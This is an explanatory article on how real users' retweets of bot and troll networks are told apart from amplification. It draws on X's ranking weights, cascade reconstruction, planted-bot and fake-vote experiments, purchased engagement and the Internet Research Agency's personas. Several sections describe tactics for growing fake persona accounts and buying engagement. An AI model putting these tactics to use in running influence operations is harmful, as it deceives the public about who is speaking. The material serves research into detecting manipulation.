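# Why real people retweet bot networks, and how their retweets are told apart from amplification

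## What a retweet count does and does not show

A retweet shares another account's post with one's own followers. X, called Twitter until 2023, now calls this a repost, but researchers mostly still say "retweet". Anyone can see how many retweets a post has, and it is natural to read that number as a rough count of the people who thought the post worth sharing.

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Many such operations run networks of fake accounts that retweet one another. Ordinary users sometimes retweet these accounts too, because a post sounds like the opinion, complaint or joke of somebody much like themselves. The retweet count combines the fake and real retweets, so it does not show how many real people shared the post. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how posts travel, who runs the accounts, and what the platform records.

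### How a post travels on X

The older way a retweet spreads a post is through the retweeter's followers. According to X's *Repost FAQs*, a reposted post appears in their timelines under its author's name, with an icon and the name of the person who reposted it. Followers therefore see a familiar name alongside a stranger's. This makes a real person's retweet worth more to a fake account than a fake retweet, because it reaches a real audience and comes close to introducing the account to them.

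The newer route is the ranked feed, which X calls "For you". It adds posts from strangers, while the "Following" timeline holds only posts from accounts the user has chosen. X says it picks strangers' posts partly by how popular they are and how people in the user's network are responding to them. These posts make up half or more of "For you", according to figures cited in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2024).

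X has published much of the code behind this feed. In notes from May, X (2026) described a system that gathers recent posts from followed accounts, searches for promising ones elsewhere, and then predicts how likely this particular reader is to like, reply to, repost, block or report each of them. A post's score is the weighted sum of those predictions:

Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

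Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported the weights that X released in August: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 5 for a reply. Suppose the model predicts a 2% chance that a reader will like a post, a 0.5% chance that they will repost it and a 0.1% chance that they will reply. If we count only these actions, the post's score is 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.02. If the reader does not follow the author, X multiplies the score by 0.75, which lowers it to 0.015. The weights keep changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a user who reads the code releases, later put the weight of a like at 0.708.

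The weights apply to predictions, not tallies, so 300 fake retweets do not add 300 points to a post's score. They may still help, because X counts popularity among its signals, but finding out how much requires testing, since the formula does not show it. The effect may be small. Antipov noted, about mass complaints, that a reaction mainly affects what X recommends to people who behave similarly. If the same holds for retweets, a network that mostly retweets itself will mostly change the feeds of its own accounts.

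A fake account may also reach strangers without amplification. The August settings included a boost for little-known authors. It could lift a post towards roughly fifteenth place in a feed if the post was less than a day old and had few views, and its author had under 1,000 followers. X applied some settings differently to different users.

### Who runs the accounts

A social bot is an account that software runs, wholly or in part, whatever its purpose. In *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng and Carley (2025) define bots to include accounts that post public health updates as well as accounts that spread falsehoods. Across Twitter discussions of seven events, they labelled about 20% of users as bots on average, and 43% in the discussion of the 2020 US election. The labels came from a classifier, a program that estimates how likely an account is to be automated (its "bot score"), so any mistakes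 the program makes affect these percentages.

A persona account has an invented identity. For example, an employee in an office abroad might pose as a nurse in Ohio. The people who run many of these accounts by hand are usually called "trolls". Software can also write a persona's posts, so a persona account may or may not be a bot. Researchers call accounts that combine human and automated control "cyborgs". *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) describes them as human-assisted bots and bot-assisted humans. A person might write the posts, for instance, and use a script to retweet.

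Ng and Carley cite behavioural studies in which people could not tell bots from human users, including one in which students of computer security did about as well as random guessing. A real person's retweet of a fake account is therefore poor evidence that the person knew of the deception or approved of it.

Coordinated behaviour means unusually similar activity by several accounts, such as repeatedly retweeting the same obscure posts. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) treats it as independent of both automation and deceit. Activists and pop fans coordinate under their own identities, for example, and one person with one fake account can deceive people without coordinating with anyone. Researchers have become fairly good at finding coordination but, according to the same paper, have had much less success in telling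 the authentic kind from the inauthentic.

### Two ways to win real attention

A fake account can post what a real person might have posted, such as a complaint about rail fares or a joke about a minister. Readers who agree with the complaint or laugh at the joke retweet it for the same reasons they would retweet a real person's, so a fake account can get retweets without the help of other fake accounts.

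The network can also make the post look popular through amplification, which means supplying likes, retweets or replies so that a post seems well received or reaches more feeds. Amplification can influence both the ranking system and readers, who see a large number and infer that the post deserves a look. Tsvetkova and colleagues name this reliance on information from others as the main way behaviour spreads through networks of people and machines. In one of their examples, from an online cryptocurrency market, traders followed a bot's purchases with their own and drove up the volume of buying. People risk far less by retweeting than by buying, and may retweet for other reasons, so the example shows only that people sometimes follow a machine's lead.

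An operation can both use fake accounts to put a post in front of people and word the post to encourage them to pass it on. Engagement from real people outside the network, acting on their own, is called organic whether amplification or wording drew them in. The word "organic" alone therefore doesn't show what the fake accounts achieved.

### One post with a thousand retweets

Suppose a fake account's post gets 1,000 retweets, 300 of them from accounts that investigators have listed as part of its network. Those 300 are internal retweets. The other 700 are external, which means only that they come from accounts not on the list. Real people made 600 of them. The remaining 100 came from bots, some unrelated to the operation and some belonging to the network but missed by the investigators.

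Suppose that 450 of the 600 people would have shared the post without help from the network. The other 150 shared it only because amplification made it visible or look popular, so their retweets are induced.

| Figure | Retweets | Question it answers |
|---|---:|---|
| Total | 1,000 | How big does the response look to a passer-by? |
| Internal | 300 | How much of it did the known network supply? |
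| External | 700 | How much came from all other accounts, bots included? |
| By real people | 600 | How many people passed the post on? |
| Induced | 150 | How many of those people did amplification add? |
| Not induced | 450 | How many people would have shared it anyway? |

The rows are easy to confuse. A journalist who reports that 70% of the retweets came from real people has taken "external" to mean "human"; the right figure is 60%. Crediting the amplification with all 600 real people's retweets overstates its effect fourfold, since the 300 fake retweets brought in 150 real ones.

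The split between internal and external retweets also depends on how complete the list of network accounts is. If investigators later trace 80 of the 100 bots to the network, internal retweets rise to 380 and external ones fall to 620, even though there are no new retweets.

The induced figure is the hardest to measure because it depends on what would have happened without the amplification. If all 600 people had retweeted only because of the amplification, the post would still show the same 1,000 retweets from the same accounts. To tell the two situations apart, researchers have to compare similar posts with and without amplification, ideally assigning it at random.

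The 450 retweets do not show that the operation failed, because "induced" refers only to retweets caused by amplification. If the network wrote the post, its writing won over those 450 people, who would have had nothing to share without the network.

### The missing path

It would help to know how each of the 600 people came across the post, but public data do not include this. X's website lists only the latest 100 accounts to repost a post. Developers can retrieve a longer list through X's data service, but neither list shows who passed the post to whom.

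*Analysis of flows in social media uncovers a new multi-step model* (2024) gives a simple example. User 0 writes a post, User 1 retweets it, and User 2 sees that retweet and retweets it too. The data ought to link User 2 to User 1, but Twitter linked User 2 and everyone further along directly to User 0. A diagram of this data is a star with the author in the middle. The real cascade, the tree of who retweeted from whom, might be a long chain or several clusters around different people.

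Many different trees can fit the same star, in which every retweet is linked directly to the original author. The first retweeter can only have got the post from the author, the second from either of two accounts, and the third from any of three. Three retweets therefore allow 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 trees, and ten allow more than 3.6 million. *#DebateNight* (2018), a study of bots during a US presidential debate, deals with this by estimating each user's influence across all the possible trees. A more common method uses the follower graph, the record of who follows whom, and assumes that people retweet from accounts they follow. *Did State-sponsored Trolls Shape the 2016 US Presidential Election Discourse?* (2020) describes the star and the resulting tree as two rather extreme cases, because the star has no real structure and the tree rests on a hypothesis about who influenced whom. That hypothesis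 is also less reliable now that so many posts reach people from accounts they do not follow.

DeVerna and colleagues set out to measure how much such assumptions matter. Their method gives every earlier account in a cascade a probability of being the source of a given retweet:

p = γ × p(followers) + (1 − γ) × p(recency)

Here p(followers) is the account's share of the candidate accounts' total followers, and p(recency) is higher for accounts that posted more recently. The researcher chooses γ, a number between 0 and 1, to set the weight given to followers.

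In an invented example, an author with 9,500 followers posts something. A fake account with 500 followers retweets it just over eight minutes later, and a real person retweets it 100 seconds after that, ten minutes after the original post. Judged by followers, the fake account has a 5% chance of being the source of the real person's retweet. Judged by recency, it has about a 97% chance, if the chance falls with the square of the time elapsed. The combined probability is 74% when γ, the weight given to followers, is 0.25, and 28% when γ is 0.75. DeVerna and colleagues used both values. Whether the fake account counts as the likely source here therefore depends on a setting that no data can check.

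On real data the differences were large. The team took 10,000 retweet cascades from the 2022 US midterm elections and ranked users by influence, once using Twitter's star-shaped records and once using reconstructed trees. The two rankings correlated at only 0.19 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the trees, accounts in the middle of cascades gained influence and most prominent original authors lost it. In a separate set of news cascades, different reconstructions of the same large cascade typically shared fewer than a fifth of their links. DeVerna and colleagues do not claim that their trees are more accurate than others, since no true trees are available for comparison.

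Platforms have more data, but even they can't always tell whose share led someone to pass a post on. Facebook's researchers have used clicks to trace reshares, but some people clicked on several others' reshares before resharing the post themselves.

Even a complete record of how each person came to see a post would not give the number of induced retweets, those that would not have happened without the network. Someone who saw the post through a fake account might otherwise have seen it an hour later through a friend who follows the author, and shared it then, in which case the retweet was not induced. A retweet can also be induced when its source is a real person, if the user saw the post only because a colleague retweeted it and the colleague would never have come across it without the network's amplification.

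### Output, reach, engagement and opinion

A retweet count measures engagement, meaning what people did with a post. It doesn't measure output, which is how much a network publishes, or reach, which is how many people saw a post. An operation can publish tens of thousands of posts that hardly anyone reads. A retweet from a fake account without real followers raises the count but shows the post to nobody new, while thousands of people may read a post without retweeting it.

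A retweet count is even weaker evidence that anyone changed their mind. Cinelli and colleagues examined how retweets spread during the 2019 British election campaign. With that kind of data, they could study which accounts joined a cascade and how far it went, but not what the retweeters believed before and after. Someone who shares a joke about a politician may have disliked that politician for years. In that case, the operation has gained a distributor but has not yet changed anyone's mind, though the retweet may reach followers whose views are less settled. To find out whether the post changed those followers' views, researchers would have to survey them before and after they saw it, along with similar people who never saw it.

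## Experiments with planted bots and bought likes

Researchers who run fake accounts or buy fake likes know exactly which engagement is artificial, unlike investigators who uncover a bot network. They still need a comparison to measure how much real engagement the fake engagement caused, and only some experiments include one.

### Thirty-nine bots in San Francisco

In late 2014, students on a graduate course at the Technical University of Denmark ran 39 Twitter bots posing as residents of the San Francisco Bay Area to try to start new hashtags among real users there. *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment.

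The students worked in groups of two to four. They invented the personas, gave each one a picture, interests and a favourite sports team, and wrote its first tweets by hand. Software then ran the accounts, recycling other people's popular tweets and posting when Californians are usually awake. The team regularly checked with Bot or Not, a bot-detection service, that the accounts still passed as human.

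The bots gained followers mostly by following people first. Every day, each bot followed 100 to 200 randomly chosen accounts that had few followers or had the word "followback" in their profiles. A day later it unfollowed those that had not followed it back. The bots then followed accounts whose profiles gave a Bay Area location. When one of these users followed any of the bots, the other bots followed that user too, so that the user might follow them back as well. By mid-November the bots had about 25,000 followers, many of whom followed several of them.

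Some of those followers were probably other bots, which the paper acknowledges also tend to follow back. The team's bots unfollowed obvious spam accounts, but those accounts could still follow them.

Between 15 November and 2 December, the bots promoted eight hashtags that the team had never seen on Twitter before. Most encouraged something harmless. For example, #getyourflushot promoted vaccination, and #turkeyface invited people to edit a celebrity's face onto a turkey. One, #BanksySF, spread a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco. The plan for each hashtag had four steps:

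1. Each bot posts two tweets written by the students.
2. Each bot retweets the first four tweets that use the hashtag.
3. Each bot retweets 15 tweets with the hashtag by accounts outside the network.
4. Each bot likes every tweet with the hashtag.

The experiment therefore combined human writing with amplification. The retweets also let someone who followed only one bot see posts by several others.

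According to an appendix to the preprint, one script recorded each bot's followers and recent tweets every hour, and another collected every tweet containing the hashtags, from any account. For any follower who retweeted a hashtag, the team could then list the bots that had already put it in that person's feed. Because the hashtags were new, people who used them had probably picked them up from the bots, directly or through someone else.

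Mønsted and colleagues could not tell from the logs which tweets people saw, so they call the tweets that a bot published to its followers "attempted exposures" and estimate how many succeeded.

### Simple and complex contagion

The team wanted to know whether people respond to the number of times they see a message or to the number of accounts they see it from. In simple contagion, every exposure has the same chance p of producing a share, regardless of who posted the message and how often the person has already seen it. The chance that k exposures all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of a share is:

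P(share) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In complex contagion, several sources reinforce one another. Someone may ignore a hashtag from one account but join in once three or four accounts are using it. Mønsted and colleagues model this with an S-shaped curve:

P(share) = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−w(s − t)))

Here s is the number of different accounts the person has seen the hashtag from, and t is the threshold around which the chance rises fastest. w is the steepness of the rise, and "low" and "high" are the chances at the bottom and top of the curve.

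Suppose p is 2% in the simple model, and the chance in the complex model rises from 1% to 11%, with a threshold of three accounts and a steepness of 2. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Exposures, each from a different account | Simple contagion | Complex contagion |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10.8% |

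The two models give similar answers when the five tweets come from different accounts, but they differ much more when one account posts all five. The simple model still gives 9.6%, while the complex model gives only 1.2%, because the person has heard from a single source. If complex contagion is right, a network gains more when the same people follow several of its accounts than when one account posts constantly.

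Both models allow for missed tweets by including a chance q that a follower sees any given tweet. In the simple model, N published tweets produce a share with probability 1 − (1 − pq)^N. If q is 20% and p is 2%, five published tweets give a chance of about 2%, roughly the same as one tweet the follower certainly saw.

The complex model fitted the retweets better at every value of q that the team tried, as measured by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A gap of 10 points usually counts as very strong evidence, and most of the gaps were much larger. However, the gaps were small when q was below 10%, and many real followers may see fewer than one tweet in ten.

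*Complex Contagions* (2017), a review of a decade of research, cites the experiment as showing that bots can start the uptake of new hashtags, which then spread by complex contagion. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Unlike the simple model, the complex model counts accounts instead of exposures and adds a threshold. A model in which each new account added an independent chance of a retweet would help show which change improved the fit. The team also grouped the retweets by exposures for one model and by accounts for the other, which makes the scores harder to compare.

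The number of bots each person followed also wasn't random. The bots tried to get everyone on their shared list to follow all of them, so the people who followed five bots were those who follow back most readily, and they may also retweet most readily. The design still avoids a common problem in studies of real friends, who often share the same things because they have similar tastes.

A larger number of sources could also matter because it makes a message harder to miss. Mønsted and colleagues assume that a follower has the same, independent chance of seeing each tweet. But if one bot posts twice within a minute, a follower who is asleep misses both tweets. Tweets from several bots at different hours are more likely to reach that person at least once. In *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion*, Hodas and Lerman (2014) compared how people responded to repeated exposure on Twitter and on Digg,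 a site for sharing news links. Much of the apparent complexity in these responses disappeared once they accounted for a post's position on the screen. They also found that people were more likely to respond when a site displayed how many of their friends had already shared something, which suggests that visibility is not the whole explanation.

It is hard to say how many real people took part. In *Twitter Bots for Good*, a University of Southern California article, Dawson reports that the co-author Emilio Ferrara said several hashtags received more than 100 retweets and likes. Those counts may include the bots' own activity. If all 39 bots had retweeted the first four tweets as planned, they alone would have produced about 150 retweets per hashtag.

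### Which bots attract followers

The Danish students' bots all followed much the same routine, so the experiment shows little about which habits attract people. In *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (2014), Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues varied the routine across 120 bots and watched them for 30 days. Half the bots had male profiles and half female. Half became active at random intervals of up to an hour, and the rest at random intervals of up to two hours. Each time, a bot posted or retweeted something and followed one to five of its assigned targets.

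The bots also differed in how they wrote. Half posted other people's tweets as their own, choosing tweets that contained words their targets often used. The others did this about half the time and otherwise used a Markov generator, which strings words together according to which words tend to follow which in a sample of text. It is much cruder than today's language models. One of its tweets read "take me to fernandos and you'll see".

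By the end, 1,952 different users had followed at least one bot, and 1,187 had retweeted, liked, replied to or mentioned one. More than a fifth of the bots had over 100 followers. The bots received 4,999 follows in total, but the number of users is more informative because the bots in each target group followed one another. At most 120 of the 1,952 users could have been the team's own bots.

The rest were not necessarily people. The team had checked by hand that its 600 targets were human, but at least 1,352 followers were not on that list. The figure for interactions is also uncertain, because a footnote puts the number of different users who interacted with the female bots alone at 1,697, more than the total given for all the bots.

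Activity mattered most for gaining followers. It explained 54% of the variation in follower numbers when bots targeted random users, 73% when they targeted software developers, and 49% when they targeted developers who were connected to one another. But the more active bots posted more and also followed more people, so the result does not show that posting attracted the followers. Many followers may have been returning a follow, as in the Danish experiment.

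Bots aimed at developers with no particular connection to one another gained the most followers, while those aimed at the connected group gained the fewest. The gender of a bot's profile had little effect overall, though female profiles did better in the connected group.

The bots that sometimes posted machine-made text received far more interactions than those that only copied real tweets. Freitas and colleagues conclude that people could not tell the difference, which may be true of some users. But the measure combines retweets with replies, and a person might reply to a garbled tweet to ask what it means. Twitter also suspended 38 of the bots during the experiment, including a larger share of those that used machine-made text, and the comparison covers only the bots that remained. If Twitter caught the least convincing ones, the method would look more successful than it was.

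### One fake upvote

A clean test is easier to run with a single fake vote than with a network of personas. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran one for *Social influence bias* (*Science*, August 2013) on a news site similar to Reddit, where users comment on links and vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive a fake upvote, a fake downvote or no fake vote.

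Random assignment provides the comparison that the Twitter experiments lack. In Taylor (2013), *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, one of the researchers explains that a highly rated comment may keep attracting votes because it is good. When researchers give fake votes to comments at random, good comments should be equally common among those with and without a fake vote, so the fake vote can explain a later difference between the two groups.

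According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to vote it up. By the end, other users had rated these comments 25% higher on average than untouched ones, and the comments were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. If a group of untouched comments had earned 100 points, a similar group with fake upvotes would have earned 125, so the fake votes would have caused 25 of the 125 points, or a fifth of the real users' rating.

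Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect. They led some people to vote a comment down, but others countered with upvotes that cancelled this out. Fake upvotes raised ratings in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those of economics, IT, general news or "fun". The sociologist Duncan Watts, who was not involved, wondered whether the stronger response to upvotes reflected a generally positive mood on this site.

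Taylor concludes that at least part of the fake votes' effect came from people changing their opinion of the comment. He reports that the fake votes led to more voting, which could have happened just because they drew the attention of people who already liked the comment. But the fake votes also changed the proportion of upvotes within groups of users, and he found little evidence that they had attracted a different kind of voter.

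Ranking cannot easily explain the result either. As Glenski and Weninger (2016) point out in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, the site ordered comments by how recent they were, so an upvote did not move a comment up the page. They ran a similar experiment on Reddit, where votes do affect a post's position. Their program gave random upvotes or downvotes to some of 93,019 posts and checked the scores four days later. After they subtracted the fake votes, posts given an upvote scored 11% higher on average than untouched posts and were about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. They attribute most of this to the higher position that the extra vote gave a post.

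In a parallel test on 96,486 Reddit comments, an upvote did not clearly increase the average score. Downvotes lowered the average score of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%, so the corrections that Muchnik and colleagues observed do not happen everywhere, and even the direction of the effect can depend on the site.

Glenski and Weninger also cite earlier experiments outside social media. In one, people were more likely to download software after researchers inflated its download counter. In another, researchers reversed the popularity ranking of songs in an online music market, and some of the false popularity became real.

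*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) reports a more recent experiment on Facebook, which used real comments. People were more likely to click to expand a post when they could see comments under it. Clicks rose from 25 to about 30 for every 10,000 people, an increase of about a fifth, but the comments made no difference to what nearly everyone did.

These percentages don't apply directly to retweets. A voter's friends usually don't notice an upvote, whereas a retweet puts the post in front of the person's own followers, so a large number may sway people less when they are deciding whether to retweet. But a network can supply hundreds of fake reactions, and these experiments found effects from a single vote.

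### What €252 buys

An operation can hire bots instead of building its own. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research organisation in Riga, has bought fake engagement in six rounds of tests since 2019 to see whether platforms catch it. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, describe the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025.

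The team set up 28 fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, X, Bluesky and the Russian network VKontakte. It published 126 non-political posts and bought engagement for them from commercial suppliers. For €252 it received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, at about a quarter of a cent each. The report gives the same total for a separate test with adverts, so the exact cost is uncertain. Prices varied by platform and type of engagement. X had become the most expensive platform for a standard package of likes, comments, views and followers, but €10 still bought about 156,000 views there.

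The team counted how much of the engagement it bought arrived and how much the platforms removed, but it did not measure whether the fake engagement attracted any real users. It bought engagement for all 126 posts, so it had no similar posts without purchases for comparison.

The test with adverts came slightly closer. The team spent €130 on adverts from fake accounts. The adverts received 206,234 views and 200 likes, or about one like per thousand views, and the team expected these likes to come naturally from people who saw the adverts. It also bought 17,442 fake comments on the adverts for €121. Because it left no adverts without fake comments, the test couldn't show whether the comments encouraged people to like the posts.

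The removal figures show how much of the purchase survived. The team checked the supplying accounts after five weeks and the engagement after four.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% |
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 32% or 17% |

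Platforms removed half of the fake accounts on average, up from about 13% in 2024, but removing an account does not necessarily remove its likes and shares. On VKontakte, most of the engagement remained after nearly all the accounts behind it were gone. Anyone who studied those posts later would find inflated totals and few accounts left to examine. The report gives two different figures for engagement on TikTok.

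Bought engagement also makes it harder to separate a network's retweets from everyone else's. The 30,011 accounts that filled the team's orders served more than one customer. Such accounts mostly promote cryptocurrency scams and commercial products, and some in the sample also spread political posts. An investigator who listed only an operation's own personas would therefore count any retweets the operation had bought as external, along with those of real people.

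## The Internet Research Agency's American personas

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a company in St Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans on social media. It belonged to the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin and had close links to the Russian government. In February 2018 the US Justice Department indicted 13 Russians for interfering in the 2016 presidential election and named the agency as central to the effort. That October, Twitter published an archive of 3,836 IRA accounts and nearly 10 million tweets. The list of accounts let researchers separate the network's own retweets from everyone else's.

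Only part of the archive concerns Americans. Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) report in *Who Let The Trolls Out?* that 53% of the tweets were in Russian and 36% in English. The first big wave of tweets came during the conflict in Ukraine, and English tweets caught up with Russian ones only in 2016.

### A few writers and many boosters

*Twitterbots*, an analysis of the archive by the security company Symantec, identifies 123 main accounts, which mostly published new posts, and 3,713 auxiliary accounts, which mostly retweeted. The main accounts usually posed as local news outlets, political groups or hosts of word games, and the auxiliary accounts as individuals. The agency opened auxiliary accounts in batches. In May 2014, for example, it set up 514 of them along with seven fake news outlets. The average account then sat idle for 177 days before its first tweet.

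Symantec distinguished main accounts from auxiliary ones partly by popularity, requiring main accounts to have at least 10,000 followers. A persona that wrote its own posts but had fewer followers would therefore count as auxiliary, which makes the group of writers look smaller and more successful than it was.

In *Troll Factories*, Linvill and Warren (2018) read tweets from the Internet Research Agency's English-language accounts active between June 2015 and December 2017, and sorted 1,133 accounts into five types by what they posted.

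| Type | Accounts | Tweets | Typical posts |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Right Troll | 617 | 663,740 | Nativist and pro-Trump opinion, attacks on moderate Republicans |
| Left Troll | 230 | 405,549 | Posts on race, police violence and identity, attacks on Hillary Clinton |
| News Feed | 54 | 567,846 | Links to real local news |
| Hashtag Gamer | 110 | 216,895 | Word games and jokes, some of them political |
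| Fearmonger | 122 | 10,161 | An invented story about poisoned Thanksgiving turkeys |

Accounts rarely changed type, but the agency moved its staff's effort between types as events required. Over ten days in September 2016, for instance, operators worked on Hashtag Gamers and then on Right Trolls, and two days later worked on them in the reverse order. Linvill and Warren compare the accounts to interchangeable parts in a factory.

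### Opinions, jokes and good news

The News Feeds published far more per account than the other types, but the personas with opinions were retweeted more. TodayNYCity, a fake New York news outlet, posted 58,630 tweets in English. It is not on Symantec's list of the 20 most retweeted English-language accounts, so it must have averaged fewer than two retweets per tweet. TEN_GOP, which claimed to be the unofficial account of Tennessee's Republicans, tweeted 10,794 times and received just over 6 million retweets, or about 556 per tweet.

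The accounts also differed in ways other than wording. TEN_GOP had about twice as many followers, and a person seems to have run it by hand, whereas software ran nearly all the fake news outlets. Still, readers could get a local headline from many places, so they had little reason to retweet a fake outlet's copy.

The 20 accounts on Symantec's list were evenly split between conservative and liberal messages. Crystal1Johnson, with a profile about promoting the positive things that happen in "our communities", ranked second with 3.8 million retweets. Pamela_Moore13, a self-described Southern conservative, came third with 2.2 million. Several others celebrated Black beauty and achievement or called for gun control.

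Some of the most popular posts contained no obvious propaganda. In a 2019 essay for *Rolling Stone*, *Here's what Russia's 2020 disinformation operations look like*, Warren and Linvill describe a tweet about Warrick Dunn, a retired American football player who builds houses for single mothers. It received almost 290,000 likes, and Dunn's former coach and the rapper Chuck D retweeted it. The tweet came from "Tyra Jackson", and the two researchers believe the agency's successors ran this persona. Tyra and related accounts also told their followers that Joe Biden did not deserve their votes. Warren and Linvill see the heartwarming posts as a way to gain an audience for such messages.

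Another persona, PoliteMelanie, tweeted a joke in the autumn of 2018 that got more than 90,000 retweets. Her cousin's class had supposedly asked 1,000 conservative Christians what they would do if their child turned out to be a "homo sapiens", and 55% said they would disown the child. PoliteMelanie had only 20,000 followers, so the joke must have spread well beyond them. Unlike the tweet about Dunn, it also had a political message, inviting educated, left-wing readers to feel disgust at people they already looked down on.

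Little of the agency's output depended on invented news. *Analysis of Strategy and Spread of Russia-sponsored Content in the US* (2018) examined 471,000 English-language tweets and found that many linked to well-known websites such as the *New York Times*. The Fearmongers, the only type that Linvill and Warren defined by a made-up event, wrote about 0.5% of the tweets in their table. The other tweets were not all true. Left Trolls spread dubious claims about Clinton, for example, and PoliteMelanie's survey was a reworked urban legend. But much of the material was opinion, humour or real news, and the main deception was about who was posting it.

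### Making friends

A new account has no followers, so it needs some way of meeting people. Linvill and Warren studied how the personas did this in *Engaging with others* (2020), by tracking how often they replied to outsiders and retweeted them. The Left and Right Trolls went through three phases:

1. **Introduction.** The personas replied to prominent accounts in the community they wanted to join. These replies made up about 15% of an average account's output at first, and less than 5% by its thousandth tweet.
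2. **Growth.** The personas divided their output about equally between posts of their own and retweets of outsiders. Their average number of followers rose steadily.
3. **Amplification.** From September or October 2016, more than 90% of their output consisted of retweets of outsiders.

The medians rose much less than the averages, especially among Left Trolls, so a few successful personas probably gained many of the new followers.

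During the third phase, the personas retweeted more than 100,000 accounts outside the network. These accounts generally shared the politics of the persona that retweeted them, and they had fewer followers than the accounts people normally retweet in political discussions. Linvill and Warren suggest that the agency wanted to make real people with useful opinions more prominent. The tweets do not reveal the motive, however, and the agency may also have wanted the personas to look like active members of the community. Either way, real people's posts received fake retweets, so researchers who look only at the personas' own posts will miss much of the network's amplification.

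The communities mostly welcomed the personas. For *Talking to Trolls*, Linvill, Warren and Moore (2021) collected about 210,000 replies, quote tweets and other mentions of IRA accounts from the month around the 2016 election. They read a random sample of 5,000. About three-quarters of the tweets they could classify supported the persona's views, and about 14% attacked them. They then trained a program on these labels to estimate support in other tweets. It estimated that the Left and Right Trolls got about as much support as people usually get when others mention them in political tweets.

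Right Trolls also got about 40% more retweets on days when the responses to them were unusually supportive. Linvill and colleagues do not claim that the support caused the retweets, because an appealing post tends to attract both. For Left Trolls, they found no clear relationship after accounting for differences between accounts and days. The replies suggest that many users engaged with the personas because they agreed with them, though people who reply may differ from the much larger number who only retweet.

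### Jokes on Reddit

In April 2018 Reddit published a list of 944 accounts it had linked to the Russian government. Zannettou and colleagues found 21,321 posts and comments by 335 of them. About 6% were in r/funny, a forum for jokes, and 4% were in r/AskReddit, where users ask each other questions. More than a quarter of the links led to Imgur, an image-sharing site.

Zannettou and colleagues think the accounts used general forums to look like ordinary users, and posted pictures to build "karma", a score that rises when other users vote for one's posts. *TROLLMAGNIFIER* (Saeed, Ali and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar sequence as typical of such campaigns, in which accounts post harmless material to attract followers and later start pushing a message. Jokes were only part of the Russian accounts' activity. A member of the network had created the forum they used most, which received 11%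 of their posts and mainly carried news articles of doubtful reliability.

The other 609 accounts may have existed only to vote, and earlier experiments with fake upvotes suggest that this could have worked. But votes on Reddit are harder to trace than retweets on Twitter. Reddit does not show who voted for a post, so researchers cannot use the published list to tell fake votes from real ones.

### Six million retweets

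Researchers separate a persona's retweets by counting those from other accounts on the published list and treating the rest as external. Symantec found that only 1,850 of TEN_GOP's 6,000,296 retweets, or 0.03%, came from accounts in the archive. That is about one internal retweet for every six tweets TEN_GOP posted.

Some other IRA accounts followed the same pattern as TEN_GOP. *Who Falls for Online Political Manipulation?* (2018), by Badawy, Lerman and Ferrara, used a smaller collection of tweets about the election, in which IRA accounts received 83,719 retweets but retweeted one another only 51 times. Three conservative personas, TEN_GOP, Pamela_Moore13 and TheFoundingSon, received more than 89% of the retweets, so the result is weak evidence about the hundreds of less successful accounts.

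The known network's retweets are unlikely to have caused most of the external ones, since each of the 1,850 would have had to prompt more than 1,600 others. They may have mattered more in TEN_GOP's first weeks, when few people followed it. The figure also leaves out likes and any engagement the agency bought from outside suppliers. The agency did use its boosters elsewhere. IRA accounts mentioned and retweeted one another most in 2014 and 2015, according to Zannettou and colleagues, and Left and Right Trolls retweeted the agency's News Feeds heavily in mid-2015.

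Twitter's first list was incomplete. It had 2,752 names when Congress received it and 3,841 by June 2018. Reddit's list may also have gaps. Saeed and colleagues trained a program on the 335 active Russian accounts and ran it on 53,763 others that had interacted with them. It flagged 1,248 as likely trolls. About two-thirds of these showed another warning sign, such as a later suspension or deleted posts, but many genuine users also delete posts, so the 1,248 are only suspected trolls.

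Lists can also include innocent people. Linvill and Warren excluded 24 accounts on the June 2018 list from their study. Six advertised things such as diets and payday loans, and 18 seemed to belong to ordinary users. An earlier version of the list included four people whom the researchers and journalists traced and spoke to. If an ordinary user on the list had retweeted TEN_GOP, the method would have counted the retweet as internal. TEN_GOP had only 1,850 internal retweets, so this mistake could hardly change its result, but accounts missing from the list could change it a great deal.

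### Were the others human?

Symantec concludes only that many of the external retweets "could have come from genuine Twitter users". *For Whom the Bell Trolls* (2018) notes that, in addition to the 2,752 accounts on its first list, Twitter reported 36,746 that had automatically posted about the election. Some of those automated accounts may have retweeted IRA personas.

In *Characterizing the 2016 Russian IRA Influence Campaign*, Badawy, Addawood and colleagues (2018) found 720,558 users who had retweeted IRA accounts 3.54 million times during 2016. That is about five retweets per user on average, so the number of retweets greatly overstates the number of people who shared the agency's tweets.

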